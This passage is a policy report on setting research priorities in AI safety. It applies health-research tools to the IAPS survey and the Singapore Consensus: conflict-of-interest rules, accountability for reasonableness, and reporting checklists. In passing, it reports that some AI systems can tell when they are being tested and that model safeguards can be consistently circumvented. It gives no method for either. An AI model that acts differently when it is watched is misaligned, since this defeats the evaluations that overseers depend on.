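### Undisclosed payments and broken rules

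All of these rules depend on honest disclosure. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2021) combined 37 studies of 14,764 guideline authors and found that 45% had at least one financial conflict. According to *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, ten of the studies also looked for undisclosed payments and found that 32% of authors had some.

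In the United States, researchers can check declarations against Open Payments, a public database of company payments to doctors. *Industry relationships among authors of U.S. Clinical Practice Guidelines in cardiology* identified 102 authors who had received payments within two years of their guideline's publication. Forty-six had not disclosed a financial conflict. Some of the undisclosed payments may have been small, since half of the 102 received $4,050 or less. AI safety has no comparable database, so organisers would have to rely much more on what people choose to declare.

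*Analysis of conflict of interest policies among organizations producing clinical practice guidelines* (Brems, Davis and Clayton, 2021) examined 36 published policies and found that only one met all seven of the Institute of Medicine standards that could be checked. Sixteen organisations limited conflicted members to a minority, but 12 of them broke this limit in at least one of the five guidelines examined. Only 42% of the policies required members to disclose intellectual conflicts.

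*A cross‐sectional review of policies on conflicts of interest and funding* (Xun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that all 54 policies analysed required disclosure, but only 35 addressed how to manage a conflict. WHO says that disclosure alone is not enough. The organisers of an AI safety exercise should therefore decide which interests will lead to recusal before they collect any declarations.

### The cost of excluding experts

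Strict conflict-of-interest rules can exclude the people who know most. Citeline's *EMA’s Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts* reports that the European drug industry's federation made this argument about the European Medicines Agency, warning that a strict reading of the agency's policy could worsen staff shortages as research becomes more specialised. The federation has an obvious interest here, but its point has independent support.

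*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) studied how reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health judged grant applications. Reviewers were more biased about projects in their own area but also better informed about the projects' quality. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so choosing only impartial reviewers could lead to worse decisions.

Supporters of strict rules reply that conflicted experts can give evidence without voting, as the Guidelines International Network allows. The panel then keeps much of their knowledge, provided it hears from experts who disagree with one another. This is a reasonable but untested compromise. A persuasive expert can still change how other members vote, and WHO admits that little is known about how panels weigh what conflicted members tell them.

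A survey has no meeting at which experts can give evidence. The organisers could instead ask two researchers in each area for a page on what extra funding would achieve, and an informed critic for a page on why it might fail. Respondents from other areas would read both pages before rating that area.

### Whether scientists favour their own field

Li's results are the most direct evidence that scientists favour their own field when money is at stake. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, found a related bias in large Delphi surveys on future technology in Germany and Austria. People who rated themselves as top experts on a technology tended to be too optimistic about it, partly because they underestimated how hard it would be to put into practice. Those in business were more optimistic than those in universities or government. Tichy recommends panels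 that mix specialists with people who know less about the subject.

Researchers also think well of their own field's conduct. *Bounded research ethicality* reports a survey of about 10,800 researchers, of whom 29% thought that people in their field followed good research practice more than those in other fields, and 8% thought they followed it less. But the survey was about standards of conduct, and a researcher could believe that their field is honest without believing that it deserves more money.

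Closeness to a subject can also make people judge it more harshly. Krisch's *Tough Crowd* describes research published in PLOS ONE in which the harshest reviews often came from the reviewers who knew the field best. Specialists may support their field and still be hard on individual projects in it. If so, favouritism would be a bigger problem in a survey of broad areas, such as the one by O'Brien and colleagues, than in a CHNRI exercise that scores specific ideas.

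### Interests in AI safety panels

Many people on AI safety panels work for AI developers or may own shares in them. Casper and Mindermann's list of contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus includes 94 people besides the steering committee, writing coordinators and secretariat. At least ten work for large companies that develop AI models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. One of the 14 steering committee members is from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers.

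These companies have a stake in some of the agenda's topics. One of its three critical priorities is safety for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Alibaba and Meta have released such models, while Anthropic mainly sells access to models kept on its own or its partners' computers. Research showing that open-weight models are hard to secure could hurt Alibaba and Meta and help Anthropic. Nothing suggests that any contributor acted on such a motive, but the list gives only affiliations, so readers cannot tell who owns shares or recently left a developer. The accompanying note says that contributors speak for themselves and not necessarily for their organisations, but this is not a declaration of interests.

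Another common interest is funding from a small number of grant-makers. O'Brien and colleagues discuss four promising areas in detail, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had funded work or invited proposals in all four. A researcher who depends on such a funder may hesitate to give its preferred topics a low rating. Funders also take part in setting priorities. Jaan Tallinn, who has funded AI forecasting research, contributed to the 2026 Singapore text as a member of the Future of Life Institute. The institute has funded research on controlling AI systems, a main topic of the text, and seven of the contributors and organisers are affiliated with it.

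The most common conflict of interest is having built a career on the area being rated. The IAPS survey mainly invited researchers because of their work in the areas it covered, and many of them could hope to receive some of the $10 million mentioned in its tractability question. Five of the 31 people who favoured tests for dangerous capabilities and related work wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent. They may well be right, but one would also expect people seeking that funding to say this.

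O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check for favouritism because the survey was anonymous. They hoped that asking everyone to rate familiar areas would spread any bias evenly. This would work only if every area got the same share of its ratings from its own researchers and those researchers all exaggerated equally.

The James Lind Alliance avoids this problem by not letting people vote if they only do research, but that rule would leave few people able to judge technical questions in AI safety. The limit on members with conflicts is also hard to copy. The ten developers' employees make up far less than half of the Singapore contributors, but most members of any expert panel have a conflict if work on a topic counts as one. Recusal from specific topics is more practical. A researcher who studies how to monitor AI agents could leave that area blank and still rate the others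 they know.

### Reporting own-area ratings separately

The organisers could also keep everyone's ratings and publish the ratings from an area's own researchers separately. In the invented example below, 16 people rate the importance of two areas on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Raters | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| People who work in the area | 4.60 (10 ratings) | 4.50 (4 ratings) |
| Everyone else | 3.50 (6 ratings) | 4.00 (12 ratings) |
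| All | 4.19 | 4.13 |

Area A has the higher overall mean, but outsiders rate area B half a point higher. A leads overall mainly because more of its ratings come from people who work in it.

Splitting the ratings makes each mean less certain. If the ratings in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval for area A is about ±0.5 points with all 16 ratings but ±0.8 with the six from outsiders. The standard error of the difference between the outsiders' two means is 0.5, as large as the difference itself, so B's lead among outsiders could easily be due to chance. To get 16 outside ratings for area A with the same mix of people, the organisers would need nearly three times as many ratings:

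ratings needed = outside ratings wanted ÷ share of raters who are outsiders = 16 ÷ 0.375 ≈ 43

Detecting favouritism in a single area is harder still. With the same standard deviation, a survey would need about 63 insiders and 63 outsiders to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point gap at the usual 5% significance level. But the organisers could average the gap across all areas. A survey with as many assessments as the IAPS one (546) might then give a useful estimate for the field as a whole, though a less precise one than 546 ratings from different people would give, because each person contributed several ratings.

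A gap between insiders' and outsiders' mean scores would not prove favouritism. People often choose a field because they think it important, and those who work in it may know about progress that outsiders have missed. Tichy's results count against relying on outsiders for importance and insiders for tractability. Insiders know the practical obstacles, but the experts in that study were too optimistic about them. It would be better to publish both groups' means for both questions and ask the insiders to explain any large gap.

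### Anonymous ratings with declared interests

Anonymity protects people who give low ratings to a colleague's work or an employer's favourite project. A report can still disclose the raters' interests, which readers need to know, without revealing who gave which rating. Guideline organisations already combine disclosure with confidentiality. WHO keeps the full declaration forms confidential and publishes a summary. The Institute of Medicine calls for disclosing the panel's interests but keeping outside reviewers' names confidential unless the reviewers agree to be named.

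An AI safety survey could do the same in four steps:

1. An administrator who takes no part in the analysis collects names and declarations and gives each person a random code.
2. For each area they rate, respondents say whether they have worked on it, or received or applied for money for it, in the past three years. They also say whether they work for a developer or own shares in one.
3. The administrator compares a random sample of these answers with the respondents' publications and public grant records.
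4. The organisers publish one list of participants and their interests, and a separate table of ratings by type of interest.

Reporting ratings by group could still reveal an individual's rating if a group is small. Suppose six people rate an area with a mean of 4.0, and the organisers report that the five outsiders had a mean of 3.8. The six ratings add up to 24 and the outsiders' to 19, so the only insider must have given a 5. The organisers should split an area's ratings only if each group has at least five people, and otherwise publish just the overall mean. This would require at least ten ratings per area, and only 13 areas in the IAPS survey had that many on both questions. Broad categories can identify people too. For example, only one IAPS respondent gave government as their main affiliation.

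Some people may refuse to take part if their names are published, which is a problem for a survey that only one in ten invited researchers answered. The organisers could let them stay off the public list and report their interests only in totals, such as the number of respondents who own shares in a developer. The administrator would still know who they were and could check their answers.

A written consensus has no individual ratings to split, but its organisers could publish each contributor's interests and name who drafted each section. They could also adopt the European encephalitis panel's rule that someone else assesses the evidence on a contributor's own work.

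## Accountability for reasonableness as a test of fair process

Declared interests help readers judge whether a panel was biased, but people may reject even an unbiased panel's list because they disagree with the values behind it. Under accountability for reasonableness, a standard for such disputes, a priority decision is legitimate if its process meets conditions on reasons, publicity, appeal and enforcement. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed the standard in 1997 for health insurers deciding which treatments to cover.

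### A process instead of a principle

Health systems have to refuse some useful treatments because they cannot afford them all. Daniels (2000) writes in *Accountability for reasonableness* that doctors, patients and the public often believed that only money guided these refusals. Some countries set up national commissions to write principles for rationing, but the principles proved too general and unclear to use.

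Suppose a health service can afford either to give ten severely ill people two more years of life or to relieve mild pain in 5,000 others. Someone who prioritizes the worst off will choose the ten, while someone who adds up small benefits may choose the 5,000. Both positions are reasonable, and more evidence about the treatments would not resolve the disagreement.

Daniels argues that people who cannot agree on a principle can still agree on a fair way to decide. Decision-makers must give reasons for each decision, but they need not state all their principles in advance. Shared principles can develop as cases accumulate. The table applies the conditions to an invented hospital committee that refuses to buy a new heart device. The last row is a later proposal.

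| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Reasons and evidence that fair-minded people accept as relevant to meeting health needs fairly | The committee cites weak trial results, not a quarrel with the surgeon who wanted the device |
| Publicity | Public access to the decision and the reasons for it | The committee puts the trial results and the cost on the hospital's website |
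| Revision and appeals | A way to challenge the decision, and a willingness to change it | A cardiologist shows that the device helps one group of patients, and the committee approves it for them |
| Enforcement | Someone who makes sure that the process meets the other conditions | The hospital's board checks each year that the committee has published its reasons and answered appeals |
| Empowerment | Steps to reduce differences in power between participants | The committee recruits three patients instead of one and briefs them before the meeting |

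*Priority setting in hospitals* (Gibson, Martin and Singer, 2005) describes how power differences can seriously impede a fair process, and the proposal to add empowerment responds to this problem. A junior nurse on a committee, for example, may not dare to contradict a senior surgeon. Daniels had already noted that the only lay member of a committee on heart technologies was less effective than the three lay members of a cancer committee. Two committees are too few to show that the number of lay members made the difference, but the explanation is plausible.

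Enforcement here means ensuring that the process is fair. It does not cover whether funders then follow the list, although studies of research priorities often treat the two together.

### From treatments to research

A patient who cannot get a drug knows what they are missing, but nobody can be sure what an unfunded study would have found. Even so, the choice of research predictably affects who benefits. *Ethics and health research priority setting* gives the example of research on cancer genetics, which is more likely to help people with cancer than people with pneumonia.

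Research funders have no agreed principle either. One candidate is that each disease should receive research money in proportion to the suffering it causes. Wang (2026), in *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research*, argues that this would favour biomedical research over public health research, which aims to reduce health inequalities, because the usual estimates attribute suffering to diseases and their immediate causes rather than to the social conditions behind them. The choice of principle is becoming more pressing, since Millum, Aguilera and colleagues (2026), in *The imperative to embed ethics in health research priority-setting*, doubt that other funders will make up for recent cuts to national research budgets and foreign aid.

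In *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework*, Dupras, Dubé and colleagues (2024) argue that the four conditions also suit decisions about research funding and whom to study. They had earlier checked 58 genetic studies based on two large databases and found that 45 left out data from minority groups, 31 of them without giving a reason. Some of those researchers may have had a good reason, such as too few participants for a reliable result, but readers cannot assess it unless the researchers state it.

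Appeals are the hardest part to transfer. A patient refused a drug has an obvious claim to a hearing, but anyone whose topic is missing from a research list could object. Organisers could keep the number of appeals manageable by asking objectors to present new evidence or point out a mistake, and by answering similar objections together.

### What was missing from real exercises

*A review of selected research priority setting processes at national level* (Tomlinson, Chopra and colleagues, 2011) assessed nine health research exercises in eight low- and middle-income countries and found that none had a working appeals process. Malaysia came closest because it repeated its exercise and could revise earlier priorities. Cameroon listed appeals as an objective but had no plan for them. Much of the information came from presentations at a WHO meeting, so the reviewers may have missed an appeals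 process, although one they could not find is unlikely to help an outsider.

All the countries except South Africa named broad disease categories instead of specific research questions. This makes a list harder to challenge, because a critic can show that a specific question already has an answer but can't usefully object to a category like "malaria".

Brazil consulted more widely than most. Its Ministry of Health put a draft by 510 professionals online for 45 days of public comment, according to Romero and Quental (2014) in *Research for better health*. Tomlinson and colleagues still recorded no appeals process, which would let people challenge the reasons for the final decision rather than only comment on a draft.

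Romero and Quental applied the four conditions to three exercises in Panama:

| Exercise | Participants | Relevance | Publicity | Revision | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for 2006–2010 | 6 researchers from 2 institutions | Met | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Workshop in 2007 | 65 people from government, universities and other sectors | Met | Not met | Not met | Partly met |
| Plan for 2010–2014 | Committee of 13, with 3 collaborators | Met | Not met | Met | Not met |

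All three failed on publicity because the wider public had no chance to discuss the agenda before officials approved it.

*Evaluating health research priority-setting in low-income countries* (Kapiriri, Schuster-Wallace and Chanda-Kapata, 2018) analysed interviews with 28 people who had taken part in setting Zambia's health research priorities or knew the process well. Ten said that the organisers did not share the priorities widely, if at all, and nobody described a way to appeal. Twenty-four felt strongly that outside funders' priorities displaced the country's own, which a fair process can do little to prevent if those funders were never part of it.

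Appeals may be lacking partly because organisers consider them less important than other elements of the process. When Kapiriri and colleagues asked people involved in setting health research priorities to rate the elements of a good process, most considered all but three very important, and an appeals mechanism was one of the three.

### Objections to the standard

Relevance depends on what fair-minded people would accept, but someone has to decide who is fair-minded. A committee could dismiss an unwelcome moral argument by calling it irrelevant. Some critics therefore want panels to hear every kind of reason, judge each on merits such as consistency and plausibility, and involve the public much more. Daniels ties relevance to the shared goal of meeting a population's health needs fairly, which excludes favours to friends but few serious arguments. Dupras and colleagues would leave the judgment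 to expert reviewers, who can tell whether a technical reason is sound.

Neither answer is enough for AI safety. People who worry mainly about discrimination by present systems only partly share a goal with people who worry mainly about losing control of future ones, and expert reviewers may hold assumptions that others dispute. The organisers should at least record the arguments they set aside as irrelevant, so that others can contest the decision.

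A fair process can also produce an unjust list. A panel might hear everyone, publish its reasons and answer appeals, yet give nothing to a disease that affects a small and poor group. For this kind of reason, Nunes and Rego (2013), in *Priority Setting in Health Care*, ask whether the framework is fair as well as legitimate, and propose adding a formula that ranks health needs by their effect on equal opportunity. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, had already accepted that justice limits what a process may decide. For example, a decision must not be discriminatory. This rules out neglecting a disease because of its patients' ethnicity, but it does not settle whether the disease deserves research money that would help more people elsewhere. The framework was meant to resolve that kind of disagreement by procedure, so the group's only remedy would be to appeal.

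Another objection is that the conditions are too vague for any process to fail. The nine exercises without appeals did fail one, but the relevance condition is easier to pass. Panama's six researchers met that condition because they had consulted data on the country's health problems. They would have failed under the definition in *The accountability for reasonableness approach to guide priority setting in health systems* (Byskov, Marchal and colleagues, 2014), which requires that all relevant stakeholders have a chance to take part. Anyone who uses the conditions as a test should say beforehand what would count as failing each one.

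Kapiriri and colleagues suggest countable indicators, such as how many decisions people appealed against and how many the organisers revised. These counts need interpretation. In Mbarali, a district in Tanzania, ten health facilities published their priorities, and reportedly only one received appeals. Residents may have been satisfied, or they may have been unable to read the notices or seen no point in objecting.

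The most serious gap is the lack of evidence that meeting the conditions improves decisions. *Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level* reviews 16 evaluations, 12 of which used the framework. Eleven of the 16 assessed only the procedure, so they could not show whether the resulting decisions were better. Kieslich and Littlejohns (2015), in *Does accountability for reasonableness work*, planned a study of English health commissioners partly because so little research had tested the claimed benefits of such frameworks.

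Byskov and colleagues came closer to a test by introducing the conditions in one district each in Kenya, Tanzania and Zambia. In Mbarali, health managers visited 12 villages, learned of needs that their current plan had neglected and used this information in the next one. The visits changed a decision, but this isn't evidence that health improved. None of the three districts systematically explained the reasons for its priorities.

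The study also shows the danger of relying on interviews. Managers in Mbarali said they had invited women, young people and disadvantaged groups to planning meetings, but the records showed they had not. Community representatives joined the planning only after a fresh attempt in late 2010.

### The Singapore Consensus of 2026

The Singapore Consensus does not allocate money, so it did not have to meet a standard designed for bodies that do. But Casper and Mindermann describe its process in enough detail to apply the conditions, and they hope the Consensus will inform research funding.

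Their reasons for the three critical priorities should satisfy the relevance condition. They cite a steep rise in misuse, open-weight models that are an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and systems that can tell when someone is testing them. People may dispute these facts, but few would call them irrelevant to safety.

The scope of the text is harder to defend. It leaves out AI policy research, and the passage setting this limit gives no reason. Yet Casper and Mindermann concede in their conclusion that a lack of scientific progress may not be the main obstacle to managing risks. They add that researchers had known for years how to mitigate some of the past year's prominent incidents. A critic could reasonably argue that research on getting companies to use existing safeguards would prevent more harm than new techniques. The organisers could reply that a meeting of technical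 experts is the wrong place to rank policy research, but they should state that reason.

On publicity, the Consensus explains what it includes better than what it omits. Casper and Mindermann report that language models have been involved in suicides, and they list research priorities for mental health, but the executive summary does not explain why mental health is not one of the three critical priorities. They also acknowledge that some contributors disagree about how to rank the research, but they do not describe the disagreement in their conclusion. A short appendix could list the main proposals that the organisers rejected or ranked lower, with a one-sentence reason for each. Reporting guidelines for priority-setting studies offer a more detailed template.

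The process clearly allows revision. The second edition came out about a year after the first, and Casper and Mindermann say they added the group of topics on societal resilience because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough.

It is less clear how an outsider could ask for a change. The web announcement of the 2025 edition called the text a living document and invited views from researchers around the world, but inviting comments does not commit the organisers to answering them. The account of the 2026 process mentions feedback only from the steering committee and conference participants. The organisers could publish an address for objections, set a deadline two months before the next meeting and post their answers by topic. An outsider who argued that mental health should be a critical priority would then learn whether anyone had considered the argument.

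The account names nobody responsible for checking that the process was fair. The steering committee could ask someone who did not help write the text to compare a sample of comments with the final version and publish the result.

Nobody has to follow the priorities either. Contributors took part as individuals, so their employers have not committed to anything. This is not a flaw in itself, because organisers' obligations depend on how they use the results. A survey like the one by O'Brien and colleagues only reports opinions. Its organisers owe it to readers to describe the method accurately and correct any errors, but they need not give researchers in every low-ranked field a hearing, because the survey takes no funding away from anyone.

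A funder that stops supporting low-ranked areas owes the affected researchers its reasons and a chance to object. It cannot pass this duty to the survey's organisers, who did not decide how to spend the money. The Singapore Consensus falls between a survey and a funding decision, since government bodies helped to produce it and the word "consensus" gives it more authority than a survey. If a ministry limited a grant programme to the three critical priorities, it would still have to defend that choice itself.

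The Consensus is weakest on empowerment, as Casper and Mindermann partly acknowledge. They note that its drafters came from only some parts of the world and wrote in English, and that the discussion leaves out much of the world's population, including an estimated 3.7 billion people who do not use the internet. The organisers could accept comments in other languages and circulate translated drafts, much as the managers in Mbarali translated their priorities into Kiswahili. They could also invite several people from each affected group, so that no one has to speak for the group alone.

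### When reasons could help an attacker

Daniels writes that there must be "no secrets where justice is involved", because people should not have to accept decisions about their well-being without knowing the grounds. He was writing about health care, where the grounds are usually trial results and costs. In AI safety, they may include a working method of attack. Suppose testers find a way to make a widely used model help break into hospital computers, and a funder responds by moving a third of its budget to defences. Publishing the method would justify the decision but could also cause the harm the funder wants to prevent.

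The funder can often explain why the research matters without revealing how the attack works. For example, Casper and Mindermann write that people can consistently get around the safeguards on some models with dangerous biological and chemical abilities, but they don't explain how.

In rarer cases, even naming the topic would tell attackers where to look. Limited publicity could still serve the purpose of the standard if the funder adopted public rules for withholding information before it needed them. The rules could require the funder to:

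- publish the amount of money, the general type of risk and the fact that it is withholding details
- show the full reasons to reviewers who are independent of both the funder and the people it pays, including some nominated by its critics
- let these reviewers hear objections, require the funder to reconsider and publish their verdict
- set a date for reviewing the secrecy, and release the details once the flaw is fixed or widely known.

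Outsiders could then object without seeing the withheld evidence. If someone argued that a cheaper defence would work as well, the reviewers could check this against the evidence and say whether the argument changed their view.

This falls short of what Daniels asks, since the public has to trust the reviewers on the central point. The exception should therefore cover only details that would really help an attacker. Companies and funders may be tempted to use it to withhold commercial secrets or embarrassing test results, so the reviewers should ask in each case what the information would let an attacker do that the attacker could not already do.

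## Reporting guidelines for priority-setting studies

It is hard for readers to judge whether a priority-setting process was fair if the published account omits steps that shaped the list. A reporting guideline is a checklist of what a paper must state so that readers can assess the study. A paper could satisfy every item even if its method was weak, for example if a team asked five friends to choose ten research topics and described this accurately.

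### REPRISE, CREDES and ACCORD

*Reporting guideline for priority setting of health research (REPRISE)* (Tong, Synnot and colleagues, 2019) is for exercises that set health research priorities with stakeholders. Tong, Synnot and colleagues drew its items from 13 frameworks for running or evaluating such exercises and from 13 reviews, then tested a draft on 30 published studies. The final guideline has 31 items in ten domains. It does not cover evidence and gap maps unless stakeholders help set the priorities.

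Tong and colleagues did not vote on which items to keep in their checklist and dropped none for being unimportant, so a study's geographical scope has the same weight as its rule for excluding topics. The most important items cover what could change the final list of priorities: who took part, how the organisers reworded or removed suggestions, whether they checked if questions had already been answered, and what criteria and cut-offs they used.

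*Guidance on Conducting and REporting DElphi Studies (CREDES) in palliative care* (Jünger, Payne and colleagues, 2017) is a guideline for Delphi studies, based on earlier advice and a review of 30 Delphi studies that produced palliative care guidance. Its 16 checklist items cover running a study as well as reporting it. The most important is that organisers should define consensus in advance and decide what to do with items that do not reach it. Jünger and colleagues allow its use outside palliative care, and *International research priorities for integrated care and cross-boundary working* followed it for a Delphi study that set research priorities.

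*ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, by Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024), provides a 35-item checklist for reporting all consensus methods in health research. They started from a review of 18 studies and put a draft to a Delphi panel, 51 of whose members completed the third and last round. Among the most useful items are those on whether the organisers registered a plan beforehand, how they departed from it, and whether a steering committee influenced the panel's decisions.

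ACCORD's own development shows why the last of these matters. An item on the role of patients and the public needed 80% support in at least two rounds, but got 88%, 73% and 76%. The steering committee voted 11 to 0 to restore it because patients' involvement is essential in some exercises, including priority setting. Readers can question this decision only because Gattrell and colleagues reported it.

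| | REPRISE | CREDES | ACCORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off or consensus | State the cut-off for excluding topics | Define consensus in advance | State the definition and the reason for it |
| Registered plan | No item | No item | State whether one exists and explain departures |
| Existing research | State how organisers checked for answers | Describe how they summarised the evidence | Describe how they summarised it and whether the panel saw it |
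| Conflicts of interest | Declare them | Consider an independent coordinator | Declare them and explain how organisers managed them |
| Funding of the exercise | Name the source | No item | Name the source and its role |
| Plan to evaluate impact | Describe it | No item | No item |
| Suits a one-round survey | Yes | No | Only if the survey seeks agreement |
| Suits a Delphi study | Yes, if it sets research priorities | Yes | Yes |
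| Suits a written consensus | Yes, if it sets research priorities | No | Yes |

In AI safety, REPRISE best suits the IAPS survey. The Singapore Consensus could use both REPRISE and ACCORD. Its organisers would then have to state how much agreement a passage needed, which they don't do in their account of drafts and comments. MIT's Delphi study ranked risks rather than research, so CREDES or ACCORD would fit it better than REPRISE.

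None of the three guidelines was written for AI safety. Gattrell and colleagues say ACCORD is not intended for fields outside health, although they suggest experts could develop extensions, including one for health informatics and AI. Most items would transfer easily, since readers in any field need to know how organisers chose a panel.

### How completely organisers report their work

Exercises published before REPRISE often left out basic information. Tong and colleagues cite a review of 84 exercises on chronic disease in children, of which only 60% reported how the organisers collected and ranked the topics. In a review of 36 Iranian studies, 22 listed priorities without describing any method.

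Delphi studies published after CREDES still have large reporting gaps. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, examined papers from 2018 to 2021. They excluded 194 of 490 because it was unclear whether the study met the definition of a Delphi study or how it defined consensus. Of the 287 they kept, 62% did not report how the team analysed open-ended answers. *Delphi Consensus in Otolaryngology* reviewed 86 papers on ear, nose and throat medicine, of which only 47 gave explicit criteria for choosing the panel and only 16 had a rule for when to stop. Without such a rule, a team could keep adding rounds until a favoured item passed.

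There is little evidence on whether the guidelines help. Gattrell and colleagues write that reporting guidelines can improve reporting, but the three studies they cite are all about randomised trials. The gaps that persisted after 2017 show that publishing a checklist is not enough, but we don't know what reporting would have been like without it. Gattrell and colleagues also report that only 15.7% of the guidelines listed by the EQUATOR Network, which promotes good reporting in health research, mentioned a plan for putting them into practice.

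A completed checklist can also contain weak answers. *Youth-developed recommendations on public health planning for future pandemics* (Quinlan-Davidson, Cleverley and colleagues, 2025) lists the CREDES items with the page numbers where the paper addresses each one. One item requires measures to avoid influencing the panel's judgments. The entry beside it reads "No conflicts reported", which covers only part of the requirement. Journal editors could catch such answers by reading the entries instead of just checking that a form is attached.

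### Consensus defined after the results

A recurring fault in Delphi studies is defining consensus after seeing the ratings. Of the 30 studies that Jünger and colleagues reviewed, 22 had set a criterion in advance, five reported no definition and one excluded items by a rule made afterwards. Readers often cannot tell when consensus was defined. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, which presents a newer guideline called DELPHISTAR, lists this among the questions that papers leave unanswered.

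The timing matters because, as with RAND's appropriateness panels, the same ratings can pass under one defensible rule and fail under another. Schifano and Niederberger found percentage thresholds from 40% to 100%, with 70%, 75% and 80% the most common. Some studies also set a limit on how many people may disagree. Suppose 20 experts rate two research topics from 1 to 5:

| Topic | Ratings of 1 or 2 | Ratings of 3 | Ratings of 4 or 5 | Rule 1: at least 75% give 4 or 5 | Rule 2: at least 70% give 4 or 5, and fewer than 15% give 1 or 2 |
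|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 14 (70%) | Fails | Passes |
| B | 4 (20%) | 0 | 16 (80%) | Passes | Fails |

Both rules are reasonable, but an organiser who had seen the ratings could pick the one that favoured their preferred topic. They could do this unintentionally if one rule seemed more sensible once they knew its result. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* cites Grant and colleagues, who argue that the choice of measure can change the conclusions dramatically and that readers need a registered analysis plan to rule out this kind of selection.

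A rule for accepting recommendations can be lenient even if it is set in advance. Quinlan-Davidson and colleagues decided beforehand that a recommendation would pass if at least 70% of the whole panel, or of a subgroup defined by characteristics such as age or gender, rated it 6 or 7 out of 7. The first round had 40 people, so some subgroups were probably small, and each additional subgroup gives an item another chance to pass. The rule usefully stops a majority from outvoting a minority, but readers need to know which group's ratings met the threshold for each item.

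### The IAPS survey checked against REPRISE

O'Brien and colleagues did not claim to follow REPRISE and were not required to, but the checklist is still useful for checking what their report includes. On a fairly strict reading, the report covers 13 of the 31 items fully and 11 partly, and omits seven. Another reader might move a few items between the first two groups.

| Domain | Full | Partial | Missing | Main strengths and gaps |
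|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context and scope | 4 | 2 | 1 | Clear field and audience, but no geographical scope |
| Governance and team | 0 | 2 | 1 | Names and affiliations, but nothing on experience of priority setting |
| Framework | 1 | 0 | 0 | Own design, inspired by an earlier survey on AI governance |
| Participants | 3 | 2 | 0 | Detailed recruitment, but no countries and no direct statement on payment |
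| Collecting priorities | 3 | 2 | 1 | Sources and consultations, but no check for existing answers |
| Ranking | 1 | 1 | 0 | Exact questions and formula, but a top 15 that breaks its stated cut-off |
| Output | 1 | 0 | 0 | Scores and numbers of ratings for all 76 ranked areas |
| Evaluation and feedback | 0 | 1 | 1 | Public results, but no evaluation of the process |
| Implementation | 0 | 1 | 1 | Advice to funders and governments, but no plan to measure its effect |
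| Funding and conflicts | 0 | 0 | 2 | No statement on either in the main text or acknowledgements |

O'Brien and colleagues describe recruitment better than many of the medical papers do. They report how many people they invited in each of two waves, why they chose those people and when they sent each reminder. They reproduce the survey's instructions and name the 29 areas that had too few ratings. They admit that choosing the areas involved subjective judgment, but they do not say which areas they added or removed after consulting experts.

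The report is weaker on what should happen next. It recommends, for example, that funders pay for independent tests of dangerous capabilities within two years and start larger security programmes over two to five years. The survey's introduction told respondents that the results would inform talks with funders, but the report names no funder that had agreed to consider them and sets no date for checking whether any did.

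O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents which indicators would best measure progress in each area, so they had material for an evaluation plan. The report summarises comments on four areas but does not list the proposed indicators or explain how the team analysed the answers. A table of one or two indicators per area would have let someone check in 2027 whether the field had advanced.

O'Brien and colleagues' plans for revision are also vague. They want to explore a continuously updated survey and invite readers to help, but don't say when they will decide. They do describe what they would change, including recording each respondent's field.

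### What the audit leaves open

The count of 13 out of 31 measures how fully the study was reported, not how good its ranking is. A report written in the same way about 500 respondents would get the same count, although its scores would depend much less on chance than those of a survey with three or four ratings for many areas. Adding the missing statements on funding and interests would improve the report without changing the ranking. Their absence does not show that a funder influenced the results.

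Good reporting can make a study look worse, because it lets readers find mistakes. The text of the IAPS report ranks research on evaluation methods 12th, but the full results rank it 14th. The text also appears to give 5.2 as the average number of assessments per respondent, but this is probably the average per area, since respondents made about ten each. Neither mistake affects the ranking, and readers could not have found either one in a less complete report.

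O'Brien and colleagues do not say whether they chose the minimum of three ratings per question before or after seeing the answers. REPRISE has no item on this, but the choice does affect the ranking. A minimum of four would have removed the top two areas and put tests for deception and related abilities first. Nothing suggests that they picked the lower number for its effect, but a registered plan would have shown when they chose it. An AI safety guideline should therefore borrow ACCORD's items on registration and departures from the plan.

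### Items to add for AI safety

The date each judgment refers to matters more in AI safety than in most of medicine. IAPS respondents answered between 21 December 2024 and 4 March 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 reasoning model in January, so some respondents may have rated the areas before its release and others after. The organisers also sent a second wave of invitations in late February to experts in categories with few responses, so ratings in those categories may reflect newer evidence than ratings elsewhere. Organisers should report the range of response dates for each area and name the latest models that respondents were asked to consider.

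Reports should also describe participants' access to unpublished models and results. The IAPS survey recorded what kind of organisation people worked for, but a company employee may have no access to unreleased models, while an outside evaluator may have tested several. Someone who knows that a promising method failed in an internal experiment could give it a low rating that others can't explain. For each area, organisers should state how many raters had such access and whether confidentiality agreements allowed them to use what they knew. They should combine areas if the numbers are small enough to identify someone.

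Three further items would help readers interpret the ratings:

- what respondents were told to assume about the abilities of future systems and when they would arrive
- which AI models, in which versions, helped to propose, score or summarise the research ideas
- whether the organisers withheld any topic or reason for security, and under what rule.

The report should also give an expiry date for its list of priorities. Tong and colleagues mention suggestions that health exercises be repeated every three to five years, which is too long an interval for AI safety. Organisers could set a limit of 12 months and name the person who will decide whether to renew, revise or withdraw the list.

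## Whether priority setting changes what gets funded

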